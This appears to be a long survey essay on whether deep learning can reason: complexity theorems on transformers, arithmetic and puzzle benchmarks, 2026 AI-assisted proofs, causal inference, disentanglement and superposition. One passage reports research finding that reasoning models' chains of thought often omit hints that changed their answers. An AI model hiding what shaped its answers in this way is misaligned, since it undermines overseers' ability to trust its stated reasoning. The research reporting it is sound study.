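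In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and internal numbers of limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Some of these gates can check whether most of their inputs are on.

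David Barrington had shown in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may deepen slowly as the input grows. Complexity theorists generally assume that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can answer the cup question in one pass for lists of every length. Five is the smallest number for which this holds, because rearrangements of four or fewer objects have an algebraic structure that allows a shortcut.

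Writing down intermediate states in a chain of thought removes the barrier. If the model writes the ball's position after each swap, it can work out the next position from just the last one and the next swap, which is easy for a small network. The model also runs through all its layers again for each word it writes, which gives it extra steps of computation in sequence.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this adds. With a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input, a slightly modified transformer can track any system with finitely many states, including the cups. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, which covers most of what people consider practical to compute.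 The same year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showing that a transformer that writes T steps can do the work of any circuit with T gates.

### What the theorems leave open

The cup theorem concerns lists of unlimited length and implies little about any particular length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, so a thousand swaps take only ten rounds. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that transformers can represent such shortcuts, so a model with a hundred layers could in principle track far more swaps than any practical list would contain. Nobody expects a comparable shortcut for some other problems, such as squaring a number, taking the remainder after dividing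 by a fixed number, and repeating both steps on the result many times.

The theorems also show only that some setting of the weights can do the computation, not that training will find it. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on several step-by-step tasks, including rearrangements of five objects. Those that wrote out intermediate results did far better than those that answered directly, especially when the models had few layers. But the researchers supplied the correct intermediate results during training. A reasoning model has to discover through reinforcement learning which steps are worth writing, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

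A network with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot carry out arbitrarily long reasoning in one pass. A pessimist can point to this limit, but it does not show that deep learning lacks the skill, because a trained network can also write out intermediate steps, as people do with pencil and paper for long calculations. Experiments must test whether models use the extra steps well.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant kiwis

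In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested whether models reason through arithmetic problems or recognise them. The problems came from GSM8K, a public collection of school exercises that models might have seen in training. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that reasons through the problems should do about as well on every version.

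Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, from 95.2% to 94.9%, and larger for many small models. Scores also varied from one set of versions to the next, partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its scores on sets of 100 questions will typically vary by about three percentage points.

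Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy much more. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models.

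Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not reasoning but matching patterns from their training data. This is convincing for the kiwi error, because subtracting makes sense only as a habitual response to wording such as "but 5 of them were". However, the study did not test people, and schoolchildren may also assume that every number in an exercise is there for a reason. The smaller drop in accuracy for o1-preview suggests that the weakness depended on training, and the results are weak evidence about models built two years later.

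### The Tower of Hanoi

Several of the same researchers studied reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, using four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

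The models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to list every move, and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, versions without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less than they had on easier puzzles, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

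Alex Lawsen quickly replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed an AI model as co-author. Lawsen later called the paper a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it, but it raised two serious objections.

One objection was that the models ran out of space, because they could write only about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 10,000 tokens for ten disks and about 82,000 for thirteen. The limit explains failures from about thirteen disks upwards, but accuracy had collapsed before that. Lawsen also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, so they could express the solution even when it had too many moves to list.

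The other objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which several pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the study had marked models as failing at something impossible. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages.

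Small errors explain part of that trouble. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999 ^ (2ⁿ − 1)

This is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. The score can therefore collapse suddenly even if the error rate stays constant and very low. A constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which looks more like giving up.

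In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tried to prevent the errors by calling a small, cheap model separately for every move. They showed it the current position and had several copies vote on what to do. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that the number of steps was not the obstacle. It is not evidence that the model can plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

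In tests, newer models can also seem to reason poorly because they forget, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in 2026 when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games without access to its earlier chain of thought.

### The proofs of 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test of long reasoning than either Apple study, because one false step can ruin a proof and nobody can look up the answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes how, in May, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and presents ten further results from August. OpenAI released several hundred more on 6 October. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of that release, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science alone. It also repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal version "could have issues".

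The best-known result in the release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable can take one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the links. The conjecture is that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly every constraint can hold at once from games where hardly any can. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method.

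The proof settles how well computers can approximate solutions to many other problems. One is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing even slightly more is now known to be NP-hard.

Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. But according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the AI proof introduces a completely new construction.

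Six weeks later came the Riemann hypothesis, which Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, traces to 1859 and describes as a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers s. Apart from a known series at the negative even numbers, every s at which the function is zero should have a real part of exactly ½. An equivalent statement is that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by more than a constant times √x · log x.

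Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs in which a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the library's wording of the hypothesis was correct, that the code ran without errors and that it proved exactly that wording. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

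The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. By 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

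People do not yet understand the argument well. Rubinstein's working guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but thirteen of the statements it relied on still had no written proof. A longer human attempt held up less well. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that a mathematician posted another author's 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

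### How much the proofs show about reasoning

These proofs meet the definition of reasoning better than almost anything people write, because each step follows from earlier ones and software has checked that it does. The models could not have recalled the proofs, because none existed before, but they did draw on an enormous store of known results. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres quotes indirectly, observed that the Riemann argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The claim that systems built on deep learning cannot reason through long chains of steps is now false.

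The two cases differ in how much of the reasoning came from the model. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the strategy for the Riemann proof, which was to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps, including some in a branch of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt at the hypothesis, Claude failed to resolve it but found a different new result.

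The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus objected that the company had not explained how it got the results. *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know: the system's design, its training, its failure rate, and whether it wrote each proof in one go or revised it after feedback from Lean. Marcus wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". Synthetic data here means computer-generated practice problems and solutions.

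Without the failure rate, readers cannot judge how reliable a system is. The published proofs could be equally good whether it solves one problem in a thousand or half of them, but only in the second case would it be a dependable reasoner. The successes are still not accidental, since nobody finds a valid proof of this length by chance. The objection about transfer is harder to answer. No program can check a business plan or a historical explanation the way Lean checks a proof, so models cannot get the same training in such subjects, and a proof is no evidence of how well they reason there.

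In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) goes further. He compares mathematics to chess and argues that it was always going to yield to machines that apply formal rules step by step. This underestimates the difficulty. Machines have been able to apply the rules of logic since the 1950s, but that was not enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The rules permit countless steps at each point in a proof, and almost all of them are useless. Choosing a useful one takes judgement that the rules don't provide, and the networks evidently learned some way of making that choice.

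### Mitchell's principles for better tests

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that current tests can distinguish reasoning from the appearance of reasoning. In a podcast that accompanies Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Like an AI model, a baby or an animal may respond correctly for a reason the experimenter has not thought of.

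Mitchell published six principles for such tests in *AI Magazine* in 2026. They go back to a lecture of December 2025, which Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* summarises:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities everywhere. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations.
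3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Find out how the system arrives at its answers.
5. Separate competence from performance.
6. Analyse the errors, and publish negative results.

Mitchell illustrates the second principle with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed the conditions of the test, without making the sums harder, and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression.

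Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the third principle by giving people and language models puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and then repeating them with the alphabet in a different order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did much worse. *GSM-Symbolic* used the same method but did not compare the models with people.

Following the fourth principle, Mitchell's group tested people and three leading reasoning models of 2025 on simple versions of the ARC grid puzzles, asking for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer. When their grids were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. For the models' other correct grids, the rule they gave was wrong or worked for an unintended reason. For instance, one model relied on properties of the numbers that stood for colours, which should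 have been irrelevant.

This kind of test depends on accurate explanations of how the models reached their answers. Mitchell's group found that the models' stated rules almost always matched the grids they produced, which is some evidence that the models used those rules. But written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. A chain of thought can therefore help a model reach an answer without fully explaining why it gave that answer.

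Applying Mitchell's principles can also reveal abilities that a model's score alone would hide. When given the puzzles as images, the models did badly, but they sometimes gave the correct rule and failed only because they misjudged the size of the grid.

A proof in Lean avoids the main problem Mitchell describes, being right for the wrong reasons, because the checker verifies the steps as well as the conclusion. But a test of proving theorems may still not measure the wider ability people take it to measure. Mitchell quotes a group of researchers who warn against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success at competition problems, since such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. That example is out of date now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures, but the same caution applies to inferring ability in other fields from success in mathematics.

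### Pearl's three levels of questions about causes

Mathematical statements do not cause one another, so success at proofs says little about whether a system can find out what causes what. Frank makes a related point about science, which progresses by interfering with the world in experiments as well as by thinking. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given the most precise account of why this matters. Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions:

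- **Association** asks what one observation says about another. How likely is a storm when the barometer reads low? In symbols, this is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one has seen X.
- **Intervention** asks what happens if somebody acts. How likely is a storm if somebody pushes the needle down by hand? Pearl writes P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that X has its value because someone set it.
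- **Counterfactuals** ask what would have happened otherwise. A patient took a drug and recovered. Would the same patient have recovered without it?

Someone who can answer the questions on one level may be unable to answer those on the next. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl argued that deep learning was limited to the lowest level because it only finds patterns in data. In an interview the same year, he called its achievements "just curve fitting".

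### Two causes, one set of data

A small example shows why more data does not help. X and Y are variables that can each be 0 or 1. Each is 1 half of the time, and they agree in 90% of cases:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 45% | 5% |
| **X = 1** | 5% | 45% |

Someone who sees that X is 1 should expect Y to be 1 with probability 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. A network trained to predict Y from X will learn this number.

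The same table of data could have come about in two ways. In the first, X causes Y. A coin toss decides X, and Y then copies X with probability 0.9. In the second, Y causes X. The coin toss decides Y, and X then copies Y with the same probability.

Suppose someone sets X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y still copies X, so

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9

If Y causes X, forcing X to be 1 breaks the link by which X copied Y, but leaves Y to the coin:

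P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

A third variable that influences both X and Y could also produce the table, and then the answer would again be 0.5. A billion more observations would only make the table more precise. To choose between the explanations, a learner needs either an experiment in which someone sets X or prior knowledge, such as the fact that the barometer reading cannot cause the weather.

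Even experiments leave some counterfactual questions open. Suppose experiments have shown that 90% of patients recover with a drug and 10% without it. The drug may help 80% of patients, while 10% recover whatever they do and 10% never recover. One in nine of those who recover with the drug would then have recovered without it. Or the drug may cure 90% of patients and harm the other 10%, who would have recovered without it, so that none of those who recover with the drug would have recovered anyway. Any experiment that assigns patients to take the drug or not would give the same results in both cases.

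Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that, except in rare special cases, information from a lower level of the hierarchy does not determine the answers to questions at a higher one.

### Learning about causes from text and by acting

The theorem limits any learner that only observes, including a human, so the limit is not specific to neural networks. It counts against deep learning only if networks have only passive observations to learn from. Pearl could reasonably assume this in 2018 about a network that labelled photographs, but it is not true of systems that read about experiments or carry them out.

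Text contains many reports of interventions, such as the results of medical trials, repair manuals and accounts of what happened when someone pressed the wrong button. A language model learns from them by association, because it predicts the next word from the previous ones. However, when it has to complete a sentence about how many patients recovered after doctors gave a drug to randomly chosen patients, the correct completion depends on P(Y | do(X)).

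In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which influences the other. It was right in 97% of cases, far more than earlier programs that analysed measurements of the quantities. However, GPT-4 was given only the names of the quantities, so it may just have recalled what people had written about them. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models do repeat causal facts in this way and can't work out new ones.

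In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues used letters instead of familiar quantities so that models could not answer from memory. Each question described which variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. Seventeen language models did little better than guessing. Further training on such questions raised the scores, but they dropped again when the experimenters reworded the questions or renamed the variables. The models of 2023 could evidently recall many causal facts but were poor at deriving new ones. These questions have definite answers, though, and reinforcement learning has since brought large improvements on problems of that kind.

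Networks that act can collect the missing evidence themselves. In 2019 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues took a recurrent network with no built-in method of causal inference and trained it by reinforcement learning on many small causal systems, each with five variables linked in a different way (*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*). In each new system, the network had a few steps to gather information. The experimenters then forced one variable to an extreme value, and the network had to pick the variable that would be highest as a result. Networks that could set variables did better than those that could only observe them, as Pearl's theory predicts.

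A network can learn to experiment by imitating others. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), trained networks to imitate an expert that first tested a causal system and then used what it had found to reach a goal. The networks chose no actions during training. Afterwards they could experiment successfully on new systems, including ones with causal links that had never occurred in the training data. Language models learn in a similar way, since they are trained on text that includes many accounts of people finding things out.

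The results on ARC-AGI-3 support the same conclusion on a larger scale, since a player has to discover the rules of each game by acting. Programming gives models similar practice. To find a fault, a model changes one line, runs the program and checks whether the error disappears, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect capable systems to learn about causes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that any agent that keeps making nearly optimal decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. This links causal reasoning to generalisation, because a network that relies on associations will fail when someone changes the causes of those associations. The theorem does not show that deep learning will produce an agent that adapts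 this well.

In the experiments with five variables, the games and the faulty programs, a system can easily try something and see the result within seconds. In medicine or economics, an experiment can take years, cost millions or be unethical, so researchers often have to infer causes from observations and background knowledge. Systems that learn well from quick, easy experiments may have had little practice at this. People also find it harder than experimenting, and economists, for example, still disagree about the causes of the Great Depression.

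## Disentangled representations

To work out what a cause does, a system has to represent it separately enough to consider changing it and nothing else. Raw data are seldom divided up this way. A picture reaches a network as thousands of pixel values, and moving one object even slightly changes many of them. Pessimists doubt that deep learning turns such input into representations that separate the features of the world.

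### Factors of variation

Each picture in a collection might show a single square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shape can be any colour and anywhere in the picture. Shape, colour, horizontal position and vertical position are then the factors of variation, the few quantities that determine everything about a picture.

Suppose a network encodes each picture of a shape as four numbers. In a disentangled code, each number stands for one factor, so moving the shape to the right changes only one number. In an entangled code, the same movement changes all four. Both codes can contain the same information, but the colour can be read from one number in the disentangled code and has to be calculated from all four in the entangled one.

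Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent popularised this idea in *Representation Learning* (2013), informally describing the aim as separating the factors of variation. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues state the usual intuition more precisely: a change in one factor should change one part of the representation. They add that no formal definition is widely accepted.

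Colour shows why a formal definition is difficult. Hues form a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. If a single number represents hue, it has to jump somewhere on that circle, so two almost identical reds can get very different values.

Irina Higgins and colleagues avoided this problem in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) by defining disentanglement in terms of transformations, such as moving the shape sideways or shifting its hue. These transformations form mathematical groups, which means roughly that one can combine and undo them. Given a chosen division of the transformations into groups, a representation is disentangled if it splits into parts and each group changes only its own part. A part can contain several numbers, so two numbers can represent hue, the sine and cosine of its angle on the colour circle.

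The definition also explains why some transformations cannot be split into separate factors. Turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order, so rotation in three dimensions counts as one factor rather than three.

Three other words for representations are easy to confuse with "disentangled":

- A sparse representation has only a few active units at a time. A network with a separate unit for every combination, such as "red square at the top left", would have an extremely sparse code. But no unit would stand for red, so the code would not be disentangled.
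- An abstract representation keeps what different cases share and leaves out the rest. A unit that responds to squares of any colour in any place is abstract. A disentangled code can keep every detail as long as it keeps the details apart.
- An interpretable representation is one that people can understand. A network might neatly separate factors that nobody has a name for, and people might understand a unit that mixes two familiar ones.

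### Why pessimists value it

With 10 shapes, 10 colours and 100 positions, there are 10,000 possible pictures but only 120 values to learn. A system that learns each factor separately might need only a few examples of each value. It could then recognise a green heart in a corner without having seen one before, which is the visual counterpart of systematicity in language.

Cremer and Whittlestone gave disentangled representations a central place in their map of which abilities depend on which others. They hypothesised that abstract, discrete and disentangled representations underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. They drew the map without a panel of experts and called it preliminary. Language models have since acquired grammar and mathematical reasoning, so either the models have such representations in some form, or these two abilities do not depend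 on them.

Some of deep learning's leading developers share this goal. Bengio and colleagues want networks to recombine pieces of learned knowledge without disturbing existing skills, as a person does when imagining how to drive on the moon. They expect to achieve this with neural networks rather than a replacement for them.

### How a β-VAE separates factors

The best-known method for learning disentangled codes is based on the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An encoder network turns a picture into a short code, and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the picture from it. For each number zᵢ in the code, the encoder produces an average μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from the corresponding normal distribution. Bengio and colleagues compare this to packing small, noisy spheres into a larger one. If the spheres of two pictures overlap, the decoder cannot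 reliably tell them apart, which limits how much information the code can carry.

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a weight β to the usual objective. Training maximises

E[ln p(x | z)] − β · Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds picture x from the noisy code z. The second term penalises information in the code. A code number that has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture carries no information about any of them and adds no penalty. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 is much more precise and adds a penalty of about 2.3β.

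With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. A higher β increases the penalty on information in the code, so the network encodes only what most improves the reconstruction. On images of simple shapes, one number in the code often controls horizontal position and another controls size. The reconstructions also get blurrier, because encoding fine details increases the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. If β is too high, the code carries no information.

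The objective does not refer to factors, so it is not obvious why the network should separate them. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Michal Rolínek and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation. Noise is added to each code number independently, so the network does best when each number lines up with a direction that affects the reconstruction by a different amount. If two factors affect the reconstruction equally, the objective no longer favours separating them, and the network may mix them.

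### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can be sure of finding the factors from the pictures alone. A small example shows why. Let z₁ be colour, from blue to red, and z₂ horizontal position, from left to right. Both are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

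u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ √2

Red shapes on the right have a high u₁, and red shapes on the left have a high u₂. Both u₁ and u₂ have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Since sums of independent normal variables are also normal, u₁ and u₂ are independent and standard normal, like the original factors. On a scatter plot, the original factors form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

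The new code is nevertheless entangled. Moving a shape one unit to the right raises u₁ by about 0.71 and lowers u₂ by the same amount. A decoder that first rotates u₁ and u₂ back to z₁ and z₂ produces the same pictures as the original decoder, with the same frequencies. Someone who sees only the pictures therefore cannot tell which pair generated them.

The same problem arises with other distributions. Two uniform factors form a square cloud of points, and rotating it directly would turn it into a diamond. But one can first stretch each factor until its distribution is normal, then rotate the result and undo the stretching. The new numbers have the original distribution, and each depends on both factors. Infinitely many such recodings exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, according to the theorem.

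Learning disentangled representations therefore requires inductive biases, both in the method and in the data it suits. The theorem applies to every learner, including people, as does the result that observations alone cannot establish causation. The theorem gives no reason to think that neural networks are worse at disentangling than any other learner.

### What 12,000 models showed

Real methods do have biases, so Locatello and colleagues tested whether these were good enough. They trained the β-VAE and five related methods on seven sets of images, with six strengths of the extra term and 50 random starting points for each. This produced more than 12,000 codes, which they scored with six measures of disentanglement.

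The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting points, and a lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky one with good settings.

There was also no reliable way to pick the good runs without knowing the true factors. The settings that worked best on one set of images matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another set only 59% of the time. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

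These methods all learned from unlabelled, unrelated images, which is unusually hard. The theorem no longer applies when a little more information is available, such as labels for some of the images, or video. If a shape moves between two frames but keeps its colour, only z₂ changes in the original code, while both numbers change in the rotated one. A method that favours codes in which few factors change at once will therefore select the original code.

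Locatello and others showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that, under certain conditions, a model can learn disentangled representations from pairs of images that share some factors, even without labels for which factors they share. People get this kind of evidence constantly, because they see things move and can move things themselves.

### Whether disentanglement helps

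The evidence on the promised benefits is mixed. Locatello and colleagues compared how accurately simple classifiers identified the factors after training on 100 examples and on 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably make learning more efficient, although few of the codes were well disentangled.

Sjoerd van Steenkiste and colleagues tried a harder task in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019). They used the codes from 360 trained encoders to train 3,600 networks on puzzles like those in intelligence tests, where the solver has to find the picture that completes a pattern. Networks given more disentangled codes learned faster and from fewer examples.

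Milton Montero and colleagues tested recombination, the more important promise of disentanglement, in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021). They left whole ranges of combinations out of the training data. For example, a network might see squares only on the left but other shapes on both sides, and then have to reconstruct a square on the right. The networks failed at such tasks however disentangled their representations were, and could fill in only small gaps surrounded by similar examples.

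Montero and colleagues then gave decoders a perfectly disentangled code, the true factors themselves, and the decoders still failed. A decoder can learn to draw squares and to draw things on the right without learning that the two are independent. Separating the factors in the code is therefore not enough, because the computation that uses the code must also keep them separate.

Networks sometimes learn this separation without a special training objective. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) describes recurrent networks that had to gather evidence about several hidden variables. When training adjusted only the connections into and out of the network, the representations of the variables became mixed as evidence accumulated. When training adjusted all the connections, the network kept the representations separate, as an ideal statistical reasoner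 would.

### Features as directions

Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind human language, so researchers cannot score a language model with the measures that Locatello and colleagues used. They look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the model's activity encodes.

A widespread assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction. The activity in a layer is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. In the version that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives, every concept C₁ to Cₙ in the input contributes its own arrow, and the activity h is their sum:

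h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

One can test whether a concept is present by measuring how far h extends in that concept's direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version seems to be false. Language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Under Higgins and colleagues' definition, a repeating factor like this can still be perfectly disentangled if it has its own two dimensions.

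A direction usually involves many neurons, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an attempt by Steven Bills and colleagues to explain the neurons of GPT-2 in words. The explanations matched the neurons' behaviour well for just over 1,000 neurons, but not for the vast majority. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

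### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features in a layer of two neurons are enough to show how it works. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Units that set negative values to zero turn these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the information is lost.

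Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. Most features in text are like this, since few sentences mention both the Eiffel Tower and a programming error. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition using small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they found that networks represented more features as the features became rarer, with abrupt transitions, which caused interference between the features.

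This interference can lower a network's accuracy. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a small network that reached 78.7% accuracy on a task made up of logical clauses. When the researchers divided its neurons so that different clauses had their own, without adding connections, accuracy rose to 99.4%. Dividing the neurons at random raised it only to 88.7%. In this case the network's features were entangled because it had too few neurons.

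### What sparse autoencoders recover

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second network, which rewrites the activity h of the original one as a combination of many learned directions dᵢ, with strengths aᵢ that are zero or positive. Training minimises

‖h − Σ aᵢ·dᵢ‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. The second penalty lets the method avoid the rotation problem, because two features that are rarely active together form a cross on a scatter plot, and a cross, unlike a round cloud, looks different when rotated.

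*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) goes further and proves that if features are directions and can be read from the activity, only one decomposition into features is possible. This result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the proof assumes far more about the representation. But the paper acknowledges that one could also take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear hypothesis.

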